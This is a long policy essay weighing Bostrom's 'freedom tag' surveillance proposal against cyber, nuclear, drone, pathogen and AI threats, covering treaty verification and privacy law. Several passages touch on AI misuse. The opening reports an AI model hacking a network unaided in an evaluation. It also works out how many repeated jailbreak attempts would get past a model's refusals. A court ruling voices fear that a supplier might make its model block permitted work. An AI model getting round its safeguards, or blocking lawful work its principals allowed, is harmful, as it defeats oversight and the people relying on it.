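The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. Some targets are also still too difficult. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the slightly older model, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges on one test but none of the "Elite" ones. Killing millions would also take far more than breaking into one company. It would probably require lasting damage to power, water or other essential services in many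 places.

A freedom tag would film very little of such an attack. Its camera could record the instruction that the attacker typed, but security testers type similar instructions every day for work. The model would do everything else on remote computers, without further involvement from the attacker. If a reviewer looked at the alert the next morning, the median attack would already be over.

The AI provider is much better placed, because it can see and stop each step the model takes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to trick it, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need about 26 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of getting through. But 25 refusals are a good reason to investigate an account, and OpenAI monitors high-risk users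 more closely. None of this works on privately run models, so network owners have to rely on patches, backups and their own AI defenders against those.

### Nuclear material, drones and AI systems

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where controlling chokepoints has worked. States guard plutonium and enriched uranium, inspectors account for them, and no terrorist group is known to have built a bomb. Mass surveillance would add a second layer of protection, mainly by catching thieves and smugglers, but guards and radiation detectors at the relevant sites can look for them more cheaply.

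Radioactive sources are easier to get because hospitals and factories use them, but they are far less deadly. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took one from an abandoned clinic, and it contaminated 249 people and killed four. A deliberate attack could make part of a city unusable for years, but it would not come close to Bostrom's threshold.

A freedom tag is better suited to detecting armed drones than most other weapons. Drones are ordinary consumer goods, so there is no useful point at which to restrict their supply, but outside the armed forces there is almost no innocent reason to attach a weapon to one. Police today can miss even large preparations. In June 2025, after about 18 months of planning, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones that its security service had smuggled into the country. A private group would find an operation of that size much harder,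 and each small drone kills few people. Bostrom mentions vast swarms of killer drones mainly as a danger between states.

A dangerous AI system is harder to recognise than any of these weapons. Its developers would spend months doing lawful work at their desks, and they might not know what the system could do until they tested it. Cameras could catch an employee copying a model without permission, though the company should detect the copying sooner through its own computers. Monitoring large computing clusters and testing models before release would provide better evidence than filming programmers.

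### Accidents

*Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in separating biosafety, which concerns inadvertent release or exposure, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate harm. Software that searches for hostile intent can help only with biosecurity, because people who cause accidents have no harmful plan to reveal or hide.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, apparently after workers failed to replace a filter, and killed at least 66 people. The KGB watched the plant's staff closely for disloyalty, but its surveillance did not cover whether they had replaced the filter.

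Cameras in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could prevent some accidents if their software looked for mistakes. Mistakes are more common than planned attacks, so false alarms would be much less of a problem. If one procedure in 100 contained a dangerous error, and the software flagged 90 per cent of those procedures and 1 per cent of the safe ones, almost half of its alarms would be right. Only these laboratories would need the cameras.

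Even finding those laboratories can be difficult. *Cyber-biological convergence* cites experts who say that there is no official international database of laboratories at the highest containment level, and that accidents and exposures go unreported. A register and mandatory reporting would cost less than cameras. Scientists would also have to trust that admitting a mistake would not end their careers, because they would learn to hide their work if every error were punished.

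### Where watching people adds most

Universal monitoring is most useful against a weapon that needs nothing scarce and takes weeks of work that looks unlike any legal activity. Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear bomb, a bulky device that five people spend a year building from common materials, fits this description. Among real threats, armed drones and small-scale chemical weapons come closest, but neither could easily kill enough people to justify putting a camera on everyone.

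Where a chokepoint exists, guarding it usually gives better warning than monitoring people and intrudes much less on privacy. Chokepoints include nuclear material, industrial quantities of chemicals, the training of the largest AI models, and, less reliably, synthetic DNA. Commercial AI services are also a chokepoint for cyberattacks, but only while attackers need them.

Neither method offers much against "easy nukes" that somebody can assemble in seconds, a cyberattack by a privately run model, or a harmful AI system whose makers believe it is safe. Protection against these has to come from limiting the damage or avoiding the technology.

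Pathogens are the hardest case because they could kill the most people and no single method suits them. Tags would probably catch many amateurs, but at present most amateurs would fail anyway. Tags would be least reliable against trained biologists, but there are fewer of them, and laboratories could supervise them without monitoring anyone else. The case for tags would become much stronger if AI made amateurs competent while their preparations still took months and looked strange on camera. If automated equipment cut those months to an afternoon, tags would lose most of that advantage.

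## Countries outside the system, and governments as attackers

Freedom tags can catch an amateur growing a virus in a spare room only if the amateur's country requires them. Suppose 90% of the world's people wear tags that catch every attacker among them, and the other 10% wear none. If attackers are equally common everywhere, the tags would miss 820 of the 8,200 attackers.

The table shows what follows if each unwatched attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success:

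| Share of people monitored | Unwatched attackers | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,200 | 8.2 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 820 | 0.82 | 56% |
| 99% | 82 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Monitoring 90 per cent of people would be a great success against a weapon that destroys one city, because it would prevent nine attacks out of ten. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions, the same coverage would leave a more than 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even 99 per cent coverage would leave out about as many people as live in Germany, so the refusal of one medium-sized country would leave an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the pathogen were ten times easier to use, that chance would be 56 per cent.

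Attackers could also move to unmonitored countries. If one in ten of the 7,380 attackers in monitored countries did so before starting work, the number unwatched would rise from 820 to 1,558, and the chance of at least one success would rise from 56 to 79 per cent. Aum Shinrikyo did something similar in 1993, when it bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia. Investigators later found signs that it had tested sarin on sheep there. Bostrom notes that people seeking dangerous organisms can already "shop around" for countries with lax rules. A monitored country could order its citizens to keep their tags on abroad, but this would work only if the host country allowed another state's cameras.

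### Why a pandemic is different

A country can protect itself against bombs fairly well without other countries' help, by monitoring its residents, searching cargo and making visitors wear tags. A bomb built and set off in an unmonitored country mostly harms that country.

A cyberattack can cross borders without anyone travelling, and a pathogen can cross them inside people who may not know they are ill. The World Health Organization learned of the first cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. When it called the outbreak a pandemic ten weeks later, 114 countries had reported cases.

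This gives small countries a reason to let others pay. A country of 8.2 million people has a thousandth of the world's population. The cheaper of the two tag systems costed earlier, at $447 a person, would cost its government about $3.7 billion a year, but 99.9 per cent of the people the system protected from a pandemic would be foreigners.

### The "delinquent" state

Bostrom concludes that if a single release could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or something equally reliable. A state that refused would be, in his words, a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it was otherwise well governed and refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would put other countries in far more danger.

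Universal surveillance therefore needs global governance strong enough to make reluctant states take part. Bostrom writes that, in theory, a single superpower could provide this without a world government if it became dominant enough to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. He is describing what would meet the requirement, not recommending it. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because no rival state would be left to show a better way.

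This approach needs both domestic surveillance and global governance, but Bostrom observes that states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than global governance. Treaties can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The world would therefore probably have powerful surveillance inside states, and no authority above them, for a long time. Bostrom concedes that stronger control at home could then make conflict between states worse.

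### Could compulsion cause a war?

Nobody has a reliable way, short of force, to make a large state film its own citizens. Sanctions are the usual first step, but North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite two decades of them. If the refusing state had nuclear weapons, trying to force it could cause the kind of disaster the system was meant to prevent.

In the table, bringing the last 1 per cent of people into the system removes an 8 per cent chance of a successful attack. A war to bring them in would be worse than leaving them out if it had more than an 8 per cent chance of killing as many people as the pathogen would. Counting the people who would die even in a small war lowers that threshold.

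The state applying the pressure might also be wrong about the threat. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and it invaded the following month. American investigators later found no such laboratories. Much of the story came from one Iraqi defector, who eventually admitted that he had made it up.

Supporters could reply that most countries would join willingly after the first engineered pandemic, so few would have to be forced. That seems plausible if the first pandemic is small, but one that killed billions might already be the catastrophe the system was meant to prevent.

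### Biopreparat

Compulsion would at least address a state that fails to watch its citizens. It would do much less about a government that is itself preparing an attack, because that government would control the cameras. (This is part of what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability.)

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme. In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere, and that November the United States announced that it was giving up its own. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its programme.

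Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. According to a summary from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a project code-named Ferment to engineer germs that had never existed in nature. Biopreparat and three ministries had 40 to 50 facilities between them. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. The weapons were less advanced than the research. In 1990 the stockpile still contained no genetically modified germs, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a warhead for intercontinental missiles.

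The Soviet Union had extensive domestic surveillance, with one KGB employee for every 595 citizens, and this helped to keep the programme secret. Britain and the United States learned a great deal about it in October 1989, when the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain. If he had been wearing a freedom tag, the KGB might well have discovered his plans first. A system built to catch lone attackers could therefore make a government's own programme harder to expose.

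Exposure did not end the programme quickly either. British and American officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, but did not replace the officials who ran it. Negotiations over access to the military laboratories failed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

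The lack of inspections also made false claims hard to disprove. For more than a year after the United States renounced biological weapons, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was still secretly developing them. Leitenberg concludes that this did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty. But Soviet officials who believed the story could not have sent inspectors to check it.

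### Where the Convention stands in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no formal system for verifying compliance. Countries spent years negotiating a binding protocol, but the talks broke down in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

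CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, reports that by the end of the August session delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A review conference will consider the results in 2027, and the next is due in 2032.

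The 93.5 per cent figure makes the talks look closer to verification than they are. Members agree that the 2027 conference should create another working group on compliance and verification, but they disagree about what it should discuss. In February the United States proposed limiting verification to the first two articles of the treaty, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have, and many delegations objected. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding". Russia and Iran have raised their own objections to the draft. Italy's ambassador remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

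Countries also have a long-running dispute over trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon.

Biology would be hard to inspect even if governments were willing. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains the central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids everything relevant unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule has the great advantage of covering germs that nobody has discovered yet. But an inspector who finds a tank for growing bacteria has to work out what its owner intends to do with it. Software would have the same difficulty with a lone microbiologist.

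CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared. The treaty may deserve some credit, but many armies probably also concluded that a weapon they could not aim was of little use.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have an easier job because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and they can weigh both. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships out 90. It should end the year with 530. If inspectors find 521, nine kilograms are missing, which is more than the eight that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

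The method has limits. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent cannot account for 80 kilograms, about ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which monitor the material and equipment, not the private lives of the staff. Before 1991 they regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but missed a large secret weapons programme. Many countries have since agreed to let them take samples at undeclared sites.

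Detection also does not force a government to stop. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had produced undeclared plutonium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though the inspectors had given other governments more than a decade of warning. Inspectors could not account for pathogens by quantity as they do for plutonium, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial.

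### AI models that cross borders

AI companies cannot screen what people do with open-weight models, which anyone in any country can download and run privately. Even if a state monitored every commercial chatbot, its safety would still depend on which models developers abroad chose to publish.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

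If a dangerous ability first appeared in a commercial service, governments might therefore have three to six months to prepare before people could download a model of similar general ability. The estimate is rough. A model that matches another on general tests may be worse at helping to make weapons, particularly if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The largest models also need expensive computers, though people can rent them. Open-weight models can already help with software attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case in which such a model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

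No country can close this gap alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have affected models published in China or copies that people had already downloaded.

An effective limit would therefore need at least the United States and China, and they have agreed on little so far. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI,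 but neither side put this in a written statement.

None of these points commits either country to restricting open-weight models, admitting inspectors or monitoring its citizens. The incident channel could still be valuable. If an engineered disease appeared in one country, its government might suspect the other, and a quick exchange of evidence could help prevent a war over something a private group had done.

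### Agreements among some countries

Governments that would never accept a shared mass surveillance system still exchange warnings. The courier's email address that led the NSA to Najibullah Zazi reportedly came from British investigators, and the FBI passed on the referral that led to the Brazilian farmer's arrest. But governments can only share a warning after someone has noticed a suspect. Agencies also hold back information that might expose a source, and a tip sent to a repressive government could help it find dissidents.

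Supplier agreements do not require anyone to identify the attacker. In 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, exporting countries formed the Australia Group. Its members, now 42 countries and the EU, require export licences for listed chemicals, germs and equipment. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, so the buyer cannot simply order from another member. Russia and China, two very large suppliers, are not members. Rules for synthetic DNA can reach further, because foreign companies that want American customers may have to follow American standards.

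Such controls can achieve as much as very broad surveillance if they make attacks hard enough. Suppose nobody wore a tag, but the controls cut every attacker's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. The expected number of successes among all 8,200 attackers would be 0.82, the same as if tags worked perfectly on nine-tenths of humanity. Controls can do this only for weapons that need something suppliers can withhold, and they would hardly slow a government that can make everything itself.

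## What the law in democracies allows

No democracy has tried to make everyone wear a camera, as a freedom tag scheme would, so the best guide to whether courts would allow one is how judges have treated milder systems, such as phone tracking and facial recognition. Judging by their rulings, American and European courts would very likely reject compulsory tags in ordinary times. But American law gives the government much more freedom to analyse data that companies have already collected.

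### What counts as a search in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The police usually need a warrant to search, which a judge may issue only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. Watching someone generally counts as a search only if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

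For decades this left most surveillance outside the Fourth Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. People also lose protection for information they give to a company, under the third-party doctrine, which comes from cases about bank records (1976) and dialled phone numbers (1979).

The Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. It called this a search because people carry their phones everywhere, so the records reveal all their movements. The records also covered everyone, not just suspects, and let the police look back in time. All of this would be true of a freedom tag. However, the Court said it was not ruling on ordinary security cameras or on collection for national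 security.

In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied *Carpenter* to a Baltimore police programme that had used planes to photograph about 90 per cent of the city every second in daylight. People appeared only as dots, but an analyst could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house and work out who the person was. The court held by eight votes to seven that using these images without a warrant was unconstitutional.

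*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a "geofence" warrant. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police used the warrant to make Google produce anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers narrowed the list in stages until Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

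In *Chatrie*, the Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. The Court did not ban such warrants. The lower court's decision will matter for mass monitoring because police use geofence warrants to look for an unknown suspect by searching the data of innocent people nearby.

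Judges now disagree about networks of licence-plate cameras, which record people far less often than phones do:

| System | Records per person or car per day | Did the court call it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-mast records (*Carpenter*, 2018) | 101 | Yes |
| Google's location records (*Chatrie*, June 2026) | 720 | Yes |
| Plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia (January 2026) | 2 to 3 | No |
| Plate cameras in several states (Oklahoma ruling, October 2026) | About 2 | Yes |
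| Freedom tag, one frame every ten seconds | 8,640 | No ruling yet |

In the Norfolk case, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled that the city's 176 cameras were not yet unconstitutional, though a denser network might one day be. The cameras had photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times in four and a half months. But the judge noted that they covered a very small share of the roads and could not follow anyone indoors. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes the brief that civil-liberties groups filed in the appeal in April.

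In Oklahoma, Judge Sara Hill threw out evidence in a drug case because a deputy had looked up a month of a car's movements without a warrant, apparently only because it had a California plate. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill repeatedly cited *Chatrie*. Cameras had recorded this car no more often than the plaintiffs' cars in the Norfolk case, so the number of records cannot explain the different result. The Norfolk ruling came before *Chatrie*, and the police there had never looked up the plaintiffs' cars.

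In November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning and relied on the older rule about public roads (Sanders (2026), *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks the recent cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional (Tokson (2026), *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*). Until higher courts decide, the result will depend on the judge. A tag would be much harder to defend than plate cameras, since even the Norfolk judge relied partly on the fact that cameras on poles do not follow people home.

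### Searches without suspicion

If monitoring by tag is a search, the government would normally need a warrant for each wearer, and it could never show grounds for suspecting the whole population. Its best argument would be the "special needs" exception, which lets officials search people they do not suspect if the main purpose goes beyond ordinary policing and the search is reasonable overall. In 2006 a federal appeals court used this exception to allow random bag searches on the New York subway.

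In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks meant to catch drug offenders because their purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that the police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Bostrom argues that the Panopticon might pay for itself by reducing everyday crime, but using it that way would weaken the government's best legal defence.

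The subway searches were also brief, and passengers could refuse them and leave the station. People could not refuse a tag, and it would film them at home, where the Fourth Amendment gives the most protection.

### Buying data and analysing it with AI

An American agency can avoid many of these limits by buying data. Phone apps sell their users' locations to brokers, who sell them to advertisers and governments. Brokers sell willingly, so the agency does not have to compel anyone to hand over records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for location data it had bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

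*Chatrie* gives opponents of the practice a better argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". But in that case the police had made Google produce the data, so the ruling does not settle whether an agency may buy the same data from a broker.

Analysis is even less restricted, because Fourth Amendment cases mostly concern how the government obtained information, not what it later inferred from it. Suppose an agency buys a person's location history, adds their public posts and property records, and asks a language model to describe their religion, health and friends. The agency may lawfully use each source, but the profile reveals things it would have needed a warrant to find out directly. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), warned a court about what AI could do with the data that the US Department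 of War and other agencies already collect.

Bought data would still miss much of what a tag would film. It can show that a phone was at an address overnight, but not what the phone's owner was growing there.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic tried to fill this gap with a contract. It had supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War under terms that banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

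Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A Pentagon spokesman replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But if the law allows an agency to buy data on millions of Americans and analyse it with AI, a promise to obey the law does not rule this out.

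On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws:

- On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the company had no secret access to Claude once the department was using it, and that the government now accepted Claude was no riskier than other AI models.
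- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the second case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

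The contract was a weak safeguard even while it lasted. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the ban. Hegseth also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, because officials, unlike companies, answer to the public. This is a good reason for Congress to set the limits instead, but until it does, refusing the company's terms leaves a gap in the law unfilled.

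### Europe

European law starts from a broader right, the protection of private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may interfere with this right only under a clear law and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention in 46 countries.

The European Court of Human Rights allows states to intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, provided that an independent body authorises the interception at the start and safeguards apply at every later stage. It set out these conditions in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), where it found that Britain's system at the time did not meet them.

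Two cases against Russia set stricter limits. Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police apparently identified him with facial recognition, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his privacy and freedom of expression. The court said live recognition needs the highest level of justification, but it did not forbid using the technology for serious crimes.

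*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned an order for the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. The court held that a duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate because complying would weaken encryption for every user. A freedom tag would hardly be easier to justify, since it would leave the encryption intact but film the screen.

The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled since 2014 that governments may not generally make phone companies store everyone's records to fight crime. In 2020 it allowed an exception for states facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". They may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, and may have software analyse it. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision, and a person must check every match. In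 a 2022 case about airline passengers, the court also ruled out self-learning AI that changes its own criteria without human involvement.

After 9/11, German police searched university, residence and immigration records for terrorist "sleepers". They singled out about 32,000 people and found no sleepers. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that such a search requires a concrete danger, and that a general fear of terrorism is not enough. In 2023 it ruled that automated analysis of data the police already hold is an intrusion in itself and needs its own justification. The Fourth Amendment has no clear equivalent of this rule.

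The EU's AI Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance as they pass) in public places, with three exceptions:

- looking for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
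- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder and terrorism.

A country must pass its own law before it can use these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The Act also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality.

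Privacy law would be the main barrier to freedom tags. The AI Act is a smaller obstacle than it appears, because the state would know who was wearing each tag without using facial recognition, and software that judged what people did would not rely on profiles alone. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security.

It is hard to win political support for universal scanning in Europe, even to find child abuse material. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages for such material. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit these orders to suspects and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their position and supported voluntary scanning by companies. Neither the Parliament's position nor the member states' would allow an order to scan everybody's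 messages, although software recognises known images far better than it recognises an intention to attack.

### Britain and India

Britain allows bulk interception under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires approval from both a minister and a judge. Its use of live facial recognition began without a statute specific to that technology.

Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scans unlawful, because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not properly checked whether the software was biased.

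However, the court sided with the police on proportionality. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible, since the software deleted his data almost at once, and held that a negligible effect did not become weightier because many other people were also scanned. This reasoning favours any system that scans a whole crowd and promptly deletes the data, but not a freedom tag, which would affect each wearer severely.

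Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police stopped after a false match, brought a later challenge with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The High Court heard it in January 2026, and the force was still using the technology in October. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025.

India has similar principles but weaker controls. Its Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and said any interference must be proportionate. Yet senior officials, not judges, authorise phone tapping, and a committee of other officials reviews their orders. A 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies. Indian courts could apply much the same test to a tag as European courts, but until they ruled, the agencies running it would face fewer checks.

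### Is a freedom tag proportionate?

Courts in Europe and India use versions of the same proportionality test, which a freedom tag would have to pass at every step:

1. **Is there a clear law?** Parliament could pass one, but it would have to tell people roughly what makes the software suspicious. A precise list would help attackers, and a vague one would give officials the kind of freedom that the British court rejected in *Bridges*.
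2. **Is the aim legitimate?** Preventing mass murder plainly is. Each additional use, such as catching shoplifters, would need its own justification.
3. **Would it help?** A measure does not have to work perfectly, so tags would probably pass as a defence against amateurs growing a pathogen, but not against quick cyberattacks.
4. **Is there a less intrusive way?** The tag fails here today. Governments have not yet fully tried screening DNA orders, supervising dangerous laboratories and guarding scarce materials. It could pass only if a weapon needed nothing scarce and no affordable defence existed, which are the assumptions behind "easy nukes".
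5. **Do the benefits outweigh the harm?** This depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody can measure well.

The last step depends heavily on that probability. Suppose a pathogen would kill 8 million people in a country of 80 million, and tags would halve the chance of its release. If the chance without tags is 1 per cent a year, the tags save an average of 40,000 lives a year. If it is one in a million, they save an average of four. A judge might well accept severe intrusions in the first case, but would want evidence that the chance was really that high.

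EU law might prevent a court from reaching that calculation. No measure may destroy the "essence" of a right, whatever its benefits. In 2015 the Court of Justice said that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications does this. A tag would record communications and almost everything else. A government could reply that EU law leaves national security to member states, but the Court of Justice has rejected this argument where a state makes phone companies supply the data. The Strasbourg court would have jurisdiction whether or not EU law applied.

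### After a catastrophe

If a weapon had already destroyed several cities, governments could invoke emergency powers. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to derogate from (temporarily set aside) some rights, including the right to privacy, in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". It does not allow a state to set aside the ban on torture. The state may take only the measures that the situation strictly requires, and courts can review them.

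After 9/11, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could hold foreign nationals suspected of terrorism without trial. In 2004 its highest court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009. A policy of jailing everyone with a 1 per cent chance of destroying a city would apply to citizens too, so it would not discriminate by nationality. The state would still have to explain why it could not watch these people instead of imprisoning them.

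The 2009 judgment also allows a state to act before disaster strikes. That supports Bostrom's argument for preparing early, but only once a threat is imminent. Before then, a government could lawfully make tags and store them in a warehouse, since this intrudes on nobody. Installing dormant cameras in homes would be much harder to defend, because the Strasbourg court has held since 1978 that a law allowing secret surveillance can interfere with privacy merely by existing.

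The US Constitution has no clause for suspending the Fourth Amendment. Judges would have to decide what is "reasonable" when another city might be destroyed. The remark about roadblocks in *Edmond* suggests they would allow a great deal for a short time. Courts often defer to the government in a crisis. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, part of a policy that interned about 120,000 people, and it did not formally reject that decision until 2018. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war.

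Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it in 2017 only after moving several of the powers into ordinary law. India, by contrast, strengthened legal protections after its Emergency of 1975 to 1977, during which its Supreme Court had ruled that people detained without trial could not challenge their detention. A constitutional amendment in 1978 barred future governments from suspending the right to life and personal liberty, and since 2017 the court has treated privacy as part of that right.
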